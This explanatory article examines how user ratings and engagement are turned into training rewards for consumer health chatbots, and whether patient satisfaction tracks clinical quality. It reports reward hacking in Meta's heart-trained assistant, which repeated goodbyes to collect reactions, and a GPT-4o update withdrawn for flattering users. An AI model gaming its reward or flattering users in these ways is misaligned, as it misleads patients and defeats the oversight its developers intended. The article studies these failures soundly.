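# Lay-user feedback as a training signal for consumer health chatbots

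## Consumer health chatbots and how they are trained

A consumer health chatbot is a language-model chatbot that members of the public use to ask about their health without a clinician present. Some are general products such as ChatGPT, and others are services only for health. Most users are lay users, meaning people without clinical training. Companies can record how lay users react to an answer, such as by giving a thumbs-up, rephrasing the question, or returning the next day. They can then use those records as a training signal, which is a measurement that determines which answers a model becomes more likely to give. However, people mostly ask health questions because they do not know the answers, so they are poorly equipped to judge the answers they receive.

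### Who asks, and what they ask

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published in July, reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure at 230 million. The June figure was for "health and wellness questions" and the July figure for "health-related questions", so some of the increase may come from a difference in how they were counted. Microsoft AI's *Health Check* counts questions instead of people and reports more than 50 million a day across Microsoft's Copilot assistant and Bing search engine.

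Polls suggest that roughly three in ten US adults use chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, which found that 34% use chatbots for health, 25% to look for the cause of symptoms and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% use chatbots for health information at least monthly. An OpenAI survey, described in The Independent's *Over 40 million are using ChatGPT for health advice, report finds*, gave a much higher share, three in five adults over three months. However, it asked about "AI tools" of any kind, and OpenAI has an interest in the result. The Pew and KFF polls are the safer guide because they are independent and their results are similar.

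For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, and a language model sorted 3.4 million of these by subject. Health was the main subject of 10.2%, more than any of the other 27 subjects, and 49% of the people had at least one conversation that touched on it. Participants opted in, so these shares may not hold for all users. A broader definition that includes emotional support raises health's share to 22% of conversations, and only about a quarter of those are questions about a symptom or condition. The rest are more varied. A Gallup survey from late 2025, which HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) summarises, found people asking about the side effects of medicines (46% of users), the meaning of medical information (44%) and mental or emotional concerns (24%).

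Many of these people also see a doctor, before or after they ask a chatbot. But 27% of recent users in the Gallup survey said they did not want to pay for a visit, and 14% said they could not. If a chatbot gives these users a wrong answer, nobody is likely to correct it later.

Several companies now offer health chatbots. OpenAI introduced a separate health area in ChatGPT in January 2026, and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare the same month. Microsoft opened a waiting list for Copilot Health on 12 March, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health*. MedCity News (2026) also lists an assistant that Amazon developed with One Medical, its primary-care arm, and Emmie, a companion for patients from the medical-records software company Epic. Most patients use the general model rather than these dedicated products, so its training determines what they read. Among early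 testers of OpenAI's health area, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it, in ordinary chats. When OpenAI opened the feature to US adults in July, it let people use their connected records anywhere in ChatGPT.

### Three stages of training

In the example used throughout, a woman types that a severe headache has come on suddenly, and the chatbot answers that most headaches are harmless and that she should take an aspirin and rest at home. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* describes a similar exchange in an experiment by Oxford University researchers. Two participants described the same invented, life-threatening case to a chatbot. It told the one who wrote "the worst headache I've ever had" to go to an emergency room immediately, and the one who left that phrase out to take aspirin and stay home. Doctors treat a sudden, severe headache as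 a possible bleed around the brain until tests rule that out, and aspirin makes blood clot less readily.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nothing in this step checks whether the text is true. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, note that the text includes peer-reviewed research but also misinformation, health advice by laypeople and outdated guidelines, and that models can favour whatever is most common in it. For example, most writing about headaches concerns tension headaches and migraine, so the model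 is presumably more likely to continue a passage about a headache with reassurance than with alarm.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. The developer next fine-tunes the model by collecting questions with good replies and repeating the same next-word training on them. This teaches the model to respond like an assistant. It might also teach the model to ask a user in pain how fast the pain came on, if enough of the examples do so. However, somebody has to write the examples, and imitating them doesn't teach the model which departures from them are trivial and which could kill.

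In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a question, and each answer receives a score called the reward. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more probable and the others less probable. Formally, it raises the expected value of the reward r(x, y), where x is the question and y is an answer drawn from the model. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's scores and use its predictions as the reward.

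An invented example shows how much the result of training depends on r. Suppose the model answers the headache question ten times, saying "go to an emergency department" three times and "take an aspirin" seven times. A clinician scores the emergency answers 1 and the aspirin answers 0. The average is 0.3, so the emergency answers are 0.7 above it and the aspirin answers 0.3 below, and training moves the model towards recommending the emergency department. Now suppose the scores come from people who wanted comfort, and who give the aspirin answers 1 and the emergency answers 0. The average is 0.7, so the aspirin answers are 0.3 above it and the emergency answers 0.7 below, and the same procedure moves the model towards recommending aspirin.

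### Who supplies the judgements

Traditionally, the scores come from paid raters, contractors who read two answers side by side and pick the better one under written guidelines. They are affordable in large numbers, but most of them are laypeople on medical questions, just as users are. Clinicians know more but cost far more. Other models can also grade answers, usually by checking them against criteria that people wrote. This is fast, but it misses whatever the criteria leave out. Users are the fourth source, and developers don't have to recruit them because they already use the product.

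Companies mix these sources and only partly disclose the mixture. OpenAI says more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and that researchers turn their comments into rubrics, or lists of criteria for scoring an answer. The June post presents the rubrics as a way to measure progress. Executives went further in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, saying the physicians help to "train and evaluate" the health features. The July announcement mentions "dedicated training" for health conversations but doesn't specify whose judgements supply the reward.

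### Correct, liked, useful

It matters who judges a health answer because it has three properties that do not always occur together, and no one kind of judge can assess all of them.

A chatbot's answer can be true in general but wrong for the person who asked. For example, "Most headaches are harmless" is the wrong answer for a woman whose headache has a serious cause. Recognizing the error takes clinical knowledge or a later scan.

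Users are the best judges of whether they understand and like an answer, and Yam reports that nearly all people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. But users may like an answer for reasons other than its accuracy. In an October 2026 survey covered by Independent en Español's *¿Qué le preguntan los estadounidenses a la IA sobre su salud?*, half of the people who use AI for health said they would accept a clear or reassuring answer without question, and 53% had rephrased a health question because they did not like the first reply. A telehealth company that stands to gain from doubts about chatbots commissioned the survey, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

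The last property is whether the answer leads to a better decision. For symptoms, the most important decision is the disposition, the choice of what to do next, from self-care to calling an ambulance. A correct answer can still fail to guide that choice. If the chatbot answers the headache question with "thunderclap onset warrants urgent neuroimaging", a neurologist would approve, but the woman might go to bed because she doesn't understand that it is urgent. She might also miss advice to seek emergency care if it comes at the end of a long list, a fault that physicians in the study by Draelos and colleagues were told to mark down. In the Oxford experiment, only 43% of participants chose the right next step after consulting a chatbot. Chatbots also shouldn't send everyone to hospital, since most headaches are harmless and unnecessary visits would crowd emergency departments.

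A lay rating, such as a thumbs-up, measures the second property directly. It reflects the other two only as far as the user can perceive them when rating.

### How often the models are wrong

Independent measurements suggest that chatbots err often enough for the gap between what users like and what is correct to matter, though most of these measurements are ageing. In late 2024, Draelos and colleagues put 222 questions of the kind patients type into search engines to four public chatbots. Physicians judged the 888 replies without knowing which chatbot had written each one. A reply was considered problematic if it fell below what a board-certified physician would write. The share of problematic replies ranged from 21.6% for Anthropic's Claude to 43.2% for Meta's Llama, and the share of unsafe replies ranged from 5% to 13%. Only one physician judged the replies to each question, so the study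 could not measure how far another would have agreed. Developers have since replaced all four models.

In an experiment published in *BMJ Open* and reported by ScienceAlert, two experts judged half of 250 answers from five chatbots problematic and nearly 20% highly problematic. The researchers worded their questions to draw out misleading answers and used the free versions available in February 2025, so these figures probably overstate the ordinary error rate. The difference between question types is more informative, because patients mostly ask open-ended questions, and 32% of answers to those were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions. Patients also leave out relevant details. ScienceAlert describes a test of 21 models in *JAMA Network Open* in which the models failed to suggest the right set of possible conditions more than 80% of the time when given only basic details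 such as age, sex and symptoms. When they also had examination findings and laboratory results, their accuracy rose above 90%.

In a 2026 study, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, gave chatbots written medical scenarios and found that the chatbots under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, meaning that they treated them as less serious than they were. One of these cases involved a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, whose breathing was about to fail. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told KIOS that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right but made mistakes when it had to judge how long a patient could safely wait.

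OpenAI objected that the study did not represent the way people actually use ChatGPT. This is a reasonable objection to the 52% figure, because a patient in a real conversation can add a detail or ask again, and the figure describes scenarios a researcher chose, not the emergencies that reach the product. But real use can also make the advice worse. A researcher's scenario includes the facts that matter, while a frightened person may omit the one phrase that would have changed the advice, as the participant with the headache did. The pattern Nadkarni describes, in which the chatbot does well on obvious cases and poorly on those where timing matters, seems more likely to hold up than the figure.

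Models are improving, and OpenAI reports rapid progress. Its automatic monitors flagged a factual problem in 71% fewer health responses in June 2026 than two months before. But OpenAI does not give the starting rate, and a fall from 10% to 2.9% would have a very different effect on patients than a fall from 1% to 0.29%.

### Why judging gets harder as models improve

OpenAI had physicians write answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above the physicians' own. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and it measured the panel's preferences rather than patient outcomes. Still, if the result is even roughly right, an ordinary physician's example answers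 no longer give the model anything better to learn from than what it already produces.

Grading is easier than writing, so physicians can still judge a chatbot's answers for some time after they can no longer write better ones. But grading also gets harder as the answers improve. Any doctor will catch an answer that recommends aspirin for a headache that may be caused by a brain bleed. Far fewer can say whether a clear scan taken within six hours of the headache's onset is enough to rule out a bleed, or will notice when an otherwise excellent reply gets that point slightly wrong. The remaining errors take more specialised readers and more time to find. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising a system whose work the supervisor can no longer fully check.

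Users' ratings do not become scarcer in this way. OpenAI says ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week. Its physicians have reviewed 700,000 responses to date, which is less than one for every thousand of those weekly messages. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly health users rated one answer each, OpenAI would collect 300,000 ratings a week and pass the physicians' total within three weeks, at almost no cost. The woman with the headache could rate the answer as soon as she read that aspirin would be enough, hours before anyone knew whether the advice was right.

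## How ratings and usage are collected and turned into a reward

Companies can ask users to rate an answer with a thumbs up or down or to choose between two answers, or they can infer users' opinions from what they type and do next. The timing of this feedback matters because a user who asks about a headache knows more the next morning than right after reading the reply.

### What users do and what companies record

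Most chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down beside each answer. When a user taps one, the company can store the rating with the question, the answer and the earlier conversation. Some products then ask for a reason, from a list or in the user's own words. A user who has just read an answer can tell whether it was clear and dealt with her question, but she has not acted on it yet. She may also be unsure what she is rating. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) tested a feedback tool with 13 eBay users, who disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the content on the screen or to the whole feature.

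Sometimes the app shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better, and the company records which one she chose and which she rejected. She still doesn't know which answer is correct, but she knows more than someone who sees only one. If she asks about a headache and one answer recommends aspirin while the other recommends an ambulance, she can infer from the disagreement that the headache might be serious. When both answers make the same recommendation, she has little except style and tone to judge them by.

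Users also type their reactions into the conversation, and a language model can classify these remarks as satisfied ("thank you") or dissatisfied ("revise it"). *WildFeedback* (2024) reports such remarks in about 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations, with dissatisfaction in 13,582 of them and satisfaction in only 5,447. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports a much higher rate in the same collection of chats, with feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations. The amount of typed feedback found therefore depends heavily on what researchers tell the language model to look for. In *WildFeedback*, factual error is only one of nine signs of dissatisfaction, which also include style and insufficient detail.

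A typed complaint can come later than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, after the user has checked a medicine label or taken the aspirin and felt worse. It is therefore sometimes based on more information than any of the other signals. But a user may also type "are you sure?" because she disliked a correct answer. Many conversations also have no follow-up message to analyse. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a programming assistant at Google, a third of conversations contained only one user message.

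Usage records require no effort from the user. The company logs how long each conversation lasted, whether the user came back the next day and whether she is still using the product weeks later. The log covers everyone, including people who never rate anything, and by the time users return, they have often learned how things turned out. But the log does not record their reasons, so if the woman with the headache doesn't return, the company can't tell from it whether the aspirin worked or she is in intensive care.

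### Who gives ratings

Users rate very few answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant receive a heart emoji. The programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports a higher rate, 4.8% of messages, for BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. This may be because many of its users had come to try it out. None of these systems is a consumer health chatbot, so the rate for those could differ.

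Ratings come from more than a tiny group of enthusiasts. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and found that 400 had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons at some point and 152 had written a comment. Most people seem to rate occasionally, so a company needs to know what prompts them to do it.

People rate what they are able to judge. *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that builds searches of patient records for staff in England's National Health Service. The tool asked users "Was this useful?" and got a reply in 47 of 354 chats. One thumbs-down came from a pharmacist who had asked how many patients were prescribed PERT (pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy) and received a count of patients taking pertuzumab, a different medicine. The pharmacist could see the mistake at once, but a patient who asked about the same abbreviation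 might well have read about the wrong drug and given a thumbs-up.

The most dangerous answers are also rare, so even a large set of ratings may contain few of them. Suppose users rate 3% of answers and 1 in 200 answers contains a dangerous error. Then 1,000 answers would contain 5 dangerous errors and yield an expected 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 ratings of them. A company would need about 670,000 answers to collect 100 such ratings. That might take a small telehealth service years, but ChatGPT, with its billions of health messages a week, would need well under an hour. Scarcity is therefore a serious problem for small companies. For the largest ones, it matters more whether the people who rate a dangerous answer have noticed the danger, because those who haven't will rate it like any other answer.

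This calculation assumes that users are as likely to rate a dangerous answer as a harmless one, which the eBay interviews give some reason to doubt. Frik and colleagues asked each participant to imagine a problem with one of eBay's AI features and show how they would report it. Participants readily used the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant responses. For problems they considered more serious, such as potentially harmful ones, some first looked for a reporting option or customer support instead, especially if they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. The study was small, and it used imaginary problems on a shopping site. Still, I see no reason why the effect would be weaker in health, where a person who realises that a chatbot has given her dangerous advice also has more urgent things to do than rate it.

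Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* nevertheless directs users to the thumbs-down when a response "raises a safety concern". Microsoft may therefore miss some of the feedback it most needs, unless it gives users a more obvious way to report safety concerns.

### From ratings to a reward model

When a company fits a reward model to thumbs, the standard form is

P(up | x, y) = σ(r(x, y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

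Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and x is the question plus any earlier conversation. The sigmoid function σ turns the score into the probability of a thumbs-up, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance and a score of 1.39 means an 80% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its total penalty (the "cross-entropy"), which adds −log σ(r) for each thumbs-up and −log(1 − σ(r)) for each thumbs-down. The penalty is largest where the reward model gave a high probability to the opposite of the user's actual rating.

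For choices between two answers, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Suppose that 80% of raters give the aspirin answer a thumbs-up and 40% do so for the emergency answer. The scores are then 1.39 and −0.41. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a user who saw both answers would choose the aspirin answer with probability σ(1.80), or about 86%.

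Pairwise comparisons have an advantage over thumbs ratings because only the difference between the two answers' scores counts. Someone who has just read about a frightening diagnosis may not feel like giving any answer a thumbs-up, so her rating can reflect the news as well as the answer, and the reward model has to separate the two. If she compares two answers to the same question instead, her mood largely cancels out.

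Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained without pairs. They took a public dataset in which people had chosen between two answers, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest, treating each label as a separate thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model was only 3% less accurate at predicting people's choices than one trained on pairs in the standard way. This is reassuring about the formula but less so about real thumbs ratings, because people had labelled every pair in the dataset, whereas users of a live product choose which answers to rate.

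The reward model learns P(up | x, y, rated), the chance of a thumbs-up among people who chose to rate. The company wants to know what all readers thought. If half of all readers like an answer, and they are twice as likely to rate it as those who don't, two thirds of its ratings will be thumbs-up. Collecting more ratings from the same product makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true share of one half.

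The labels are also noisy, even when judging a response takes no expertise. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), crowdworkers who reviewed ratings of the original BlenderBot 3 agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. Random disagreement of this sort averages out over many ratings, but a medical error that most patients miss skews their ratings in the same direction, so collecting more of them doesn't correct it. These figures don't measure how often patients and clinicians disagree.

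### Two routes into a product

A company can put the reward model directly into training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its reinforcement learning combines signals from several sources, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. In the simplest version, the total reward is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

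The reward depends on both the weight of each signal and how well that signal distinguishes between the answers. Suppose a clinical score and predicted user approval both range from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The emergency answer gets a clinical score of 1 and predicted approval of 0.4, for a total of 0.94. The aspirin answer gets 0 and 0.8, for a total of 0.08, so the clinicians' preference easily outweighs the users'.

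Two good answers might differ in a detail few clinicians would catch and have clinical scores of 0.90 and 0.88. If users' approval is 0.4 for the first and 0.8 for the second, the totals are 0.85 and 0.87, and training favours the second. A weight of one tenth is enough for users' approval to determine which answer training favours when the clinical scores are this close. This will presumably happen more often as models improve and their errors become harder to see.

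Ratings can also influence a product without entering training. Before a launch, OpenAI runs A/B tests in which it gives a new model to a small group of users and compares it with the current one on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If a company develops several candidates and releases whichever one users like best, it selects for the same qualities as training with a reward model would, though more slowly. OpenAI used feedback in both ways for an April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model. It added thumbs data to the reward, released the update after favourable A/B results, and withdrew it within days for flattering users.

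A/B tests are good at detecting changes in what users commonly notice but can easily miss rare dangers. Suppose each of two models gives a million health answers, users rate 0.6% of them, and 80% of ordinary ratings are thumbs-up. The old model makes a dangerous error in 1 answer in 200 and the new one in 1 in 100. Users would then rate about 30 dangerous answers from the old model and 60 from the new one. Even if they recognised every one of these as dangerous and gave it a thumbs-down, the new model would get only about 24 fewer thumbs-up out of some 4,800. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 44, so a company could double the rate of dangerous errors without seeing an unusual change in the ratings.

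### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The paper by Han and colleagues, all of whom worked at Meta, is the fullest published account of how users' reactions are collected and used to change a model. Users of Meta's assistant can press and hold a message and choose a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. The team preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

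The team assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and labelled every response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Because hearts are rare, the team oversampled responses with hearts until they made up 10% of the data. This raises the predicted chance of a heart for all responses but should mostly preserve their ranking. Labelling unrated responses 0 is more questionable, because a missing reaction is weak evidence of a bad answer. When crowdworkers examined BlenderBot messages that users had left unrated, they judged 82.5% of them good.

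The resulting reward model predicted hearts well. Given one response that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in Meta's subsequent A/B tests. But it was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom give those a heart. Filtering such examples out of the data helped only slightly.

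The team started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model generated four answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best, and training moved the model towards that answer, with the usual penalty for drifting too far. Separate reward models covered helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own set of prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all versions. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions.

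| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains in hearts are small in absolute terms. At a base rate of 0.1%, the moderate version's 9.7% gain amounts to about 97 extra hearts per million prompts, and each version answered at least a million. The team reports that this gain was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though Meta randomised users, who can each send many prompts. A few enthusiastic users could account for some of the difference. The aggressive version's 28% gain is real, and it clears the threshold for significance by a much wider margin.

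The last row of the table is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. Users often send a heart as they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version learned this pattern and in some conversations said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone. The largest gains in hearts came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

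Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, a less conspicuous result but a more worrying one for a health chatbot. The team counted any question at the end of a response, including "How can I help you further?", so the model may not have asked fewer questions about symptoms. But the end of a response is where a chatbot would naturally ask how quickly a headache came on. If training on hearts discourages that question, the answers would become less safe, and users would probably not miss the question or like the answers less.

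### Whether engagement means benefit

Han and colleagues took continued use as a sign that hearts reflect something lasting. That is reasonable for a general assistant, since people tend to return to products they find useful, but it is much less clear for a health chatbot. A good answer may end the conversation because the user goes to hospital, while a vague one may keep her typing for an hour. Anxiety also prolongs conversations, whatever the quality of the answers.

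*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a platform can harm users in this way even if it wants to help them. The paper models a stream of content, such as posts or videos, and a user with two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item if the current one appeals to it, which has probability p. The deliberate self, whose interests count as the user's real interests, gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants more with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever she could have been doing instead.

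On these assumptions, the deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the user stays until the impulsive self loses its grip, which takes another p/(1 − p) items. This gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = v/(1 − q) − W × expected length.

With v = 2, W = 1, and p and q both 0.5, the average session lasts 3 items and the benefit is 1. If the platform makes its content more compulsive, so that p rises to 0.6, sessions lengthen to 3.5 items and the benefit falls to 0.5. If it instead makes the content more worthwhile, so that q rises to 0.6, sessions also lengthen to 3.5 items, but the benefit rises to 1.5. A platform that measures only session length would see the same improvement in both cases.

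The model is about media, so applying it to health is an analogy. It fits most closely when a worried person repeatedly asks about the same symptom and each reassuring reply makes it easier to ask again. If asked the next day, she might say she wished she had stopped after the first answer.

Evidence from social media indicates that what people engage with differs from what they prefer on reflection. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to people's political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown them more of what they already believed. Asking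 users what they want is therefore an incomplete remedy, especially for a patient who already believes something false about her illness.

For some tasks, however, continued use is probably associated with benefit. If a person with high blood pressure enters her readings every week, the chatbot may detect a worsening trend that it would miss if she stopped. The same goes for someone following an exercise programme after surgery. Return visits are a good sign when the task is meant to continue, but may be a warning when someone keeps asking about a symptom that should have been examined. Retention averaged over all health conversations combines both cases, so a company would have to interpret return visits according to why the person came.

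### What companies say they train on

Whether a company may use any of this for training depends on its policies, and OpenAI's have changed. While Health was still a separate area of ChatGPT, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health* stated without qualification that the company did not train its foundation models on Health conversations. The *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 29 June, made the same commitment "by default", covering conversations in the Health area and others in which the user had enabled connected health data.

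The current help page, OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, is more permissive. OpenAI still doesn't train on the records that users connect, but training on conversations that refer to those records, and on content derived from them, now depends on the user's general model-improvement setting. If a user leaves "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI may train on a conversation about her blood test, but not on the imported test result. The page also refers readers to the privacy notice, the June version of which is hard to reconcile with the help page.

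These special rules don't apply to most health questions, because people ask them in ordinary chats without connecting any records. OpenAI may train on those chats unless the user opts out. *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. The woman with the headache might not realize that her rating also lets the company train on her symptoms, her medicines and whatever else she had typed. OpenAI doesn't say there whether this exception covers conversations that draw on connected health records.

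OpenAI can train on both the rated and unrated conversations of users who haven't opted out. Because of the exception, it also gets the conversations that opted-out users rated, but not the unrated majority that would put those ratings in context.

Microsoft says it does not use the information people share with Copilot Health to train AI models, but doesn't specify whether that information includes a thumbs-down and the comment attached to it. This rule is stricter than the one for the general Copilot, where users decide whether Microsoft may train on their conversations. If a user dismisses a suggestion on her Copilot Health home page, the product takes this into account when choosing later suggestions for her, but not for anyone else.

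A promise not to train on health conversations would not rule out A/B testing. Microsoft could keep every Copilot Health conversation out of its training data and still give two models to different groups of patients, then release the one that received more thumbs-up ratings.

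## Whether patients' ratings track clinical quality

Patients' ratings can fail to reflect clinical quality because they are noise, with good and bad answers rated the same on average, or because they are biased, with worse answers rated higher. Suppose 100 people with a sudden, severe headache read an answer that sends them to an emergency department, and another 100 read one that recommends aspirin. The ratings are noise if 60 people in each group give a thumbs-up, and biased if 40 do so for the emergency answer and 80 for the aspirin answer.

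If patients' ratings are unrelated to clinical quality, training on them won't improve a chatbot's medical accuracy, and the company depends entirely on other training signals for correctness. Ratings that systematically favor clinically worse answers are more harmful because they counteract those other signals.

Researchers usually measure how well patients' ratings track clinical quality with a correlation coefficient. It is 1 if higher clinical scores always go with higher ratings, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if higher clinical scores always go with lower ratings. A coefficient near 0 can also come from opposite tendencies that cancel out. For example, patients might prefer the better answer about a broken wrist and the worse answer about a cold. Pooling the ratings for both would give a correlation near 0, even though the ratings would be useful for training a chatbot on broken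 wrists and harmful for training it on colds.

### Patients and clinicians judging the same conversations

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It describes a trial that Google ran in its Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. Google randomly assigned US adults who were preparing for a doctor's appointment to one of three chatbots, which used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in their hidden instructions. The control chatbot was told little more than to answer health questions without giving a diagnosis. The other two led users step by step, asking about the visit and the symptoms, describing what was likely to happen, explaining medical terms and drawing up a list of questions for the doctor. One of these two gave shorter answers, but their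 results were similar and the paper combines them.

After exclusions, 802 people had 866 conversations with the chatbots, and users completed a survey after 460 of them. They rated from 1 to 5 how prepared they felt, how confident they were about what to ask and about making the most of the visit, how satisfied they were, and how likely they were to use the tool again. Three primary-care clinicians separately reviewed 272 completed conversations without knowing how the study was designed. They scored each step from 1 to 5 for safety, appropriateness and completeness, and also scored some steps for fit with the patient's situation.

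The team then calculated a Spearman correlation between each survey question and each clinical rating. This correlation is high when patients and clinicians rank the conversations in a similar order. Nearly all the coefficients lay between −0.3 and 0.3, and none was statistically significant. The team concluded that patient satisfaction "is not a proxy for clinical quality".

### How much the missing correlation shows

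That conclusion may well be right, but the study is weak evidence about safety. Clinicians gave every step a good safety score in 96.4% of the control conversations and 93.7% of the others, so only about 15 of the 272 conversations had any safety shortcoming. The team could not calculate a safety correlation for the written summaries at the end of the conversations because every summary received a safety score of 5.

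Because so few conversations were unsafe, the correlation would have been modest even if patients had recognised all of them. Suppose all 272 patients had completed the survey and 28% were less than satisfied, roughly the share among those who did. If all 15 patients with an unsafe conversation were dissatisfied, the correlation between being dissatisfied and having an unsafe conversation would be about 0.39. If half of the 15 were dissatisfied, compared with 27% of the other patients, the correlation would be only 0.12, even though patients with an unsafe conversation would be almost twice as likely as the others to be dissatisfied.

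The statistical test was also strict, because Google tested whether each correlation was stronger than 0.30, the level it had chosen in advance as a moderate association. With at most 272 conversations, a correlation needed to be about 0.4 to pass. If patients had recognised every unsafe conversation, the correlation would have been 0.39, so the test could have missed it, and it would almost certainly have missed weaker correlations. These figures are approximate because the analysis used five-point scores for each step, but we clearly can't tell from this study whether patients notice unsafe advice.

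The result is more informative about completeness. Clinicians found at least one incomplete step in 103 of the 272 conversations, enough that a moderate correlation should have appeared if completeness had strongly influenced how satisfied or prepared patients felt. Its absence makes sense, because a patient who doesn't know which tests a cardiologist is likely to order can't tell that the chatbot has left one out. Also, the five survey questions were about how patients felt about the visit and the tool, which patients know better than any clinician does. None was about whether the information was correct or complete.

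Patients and clinicians nevertheless both rated the structured chatbots higher than the control. Among users of the structured chatbots, 73.8% felt prepared, compared with 57.0% in the control group, and 74.0% were satisfied, compared with 62.0%. Clinicians judged 67.2% of the structured conversations complete at every step, compared with 50.6% of the control conversations. A company that ran this trial as an A/B test and looked only at patients' ratings would have released the kind of chatbot that clinicians also rated higher.

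Average ratings can identify the better chatbot even when individual ratings are almost unrelated to the quality of the conversations. One patient's rating depends on many things besides the chatbot, such as how worried she is and how generously she scores everything, but these differences largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of people. If the gap between the chatbots were the only link between feeling prepared and completeness, the correlation across individual conversations would be about 0.03. That is far too small for this study to detect, even though the average ratings favor the better chatbot.

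The chatbots did not differ significantly in safety, so the trial didn't test whether patients would have rejected a less safe one. Patients preferred the structured chatbots, which scored slightly lower on safety. If that difference was real, patients' ratings favoured the less safe product. Patients and clinicians could also have agreed because both responded to the prepared list of questions. Such a list makes a conversation seem more complete to clinicians and makes patients feel ready, whether or not the questions are the right ones.

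### Which errors lay readers notice

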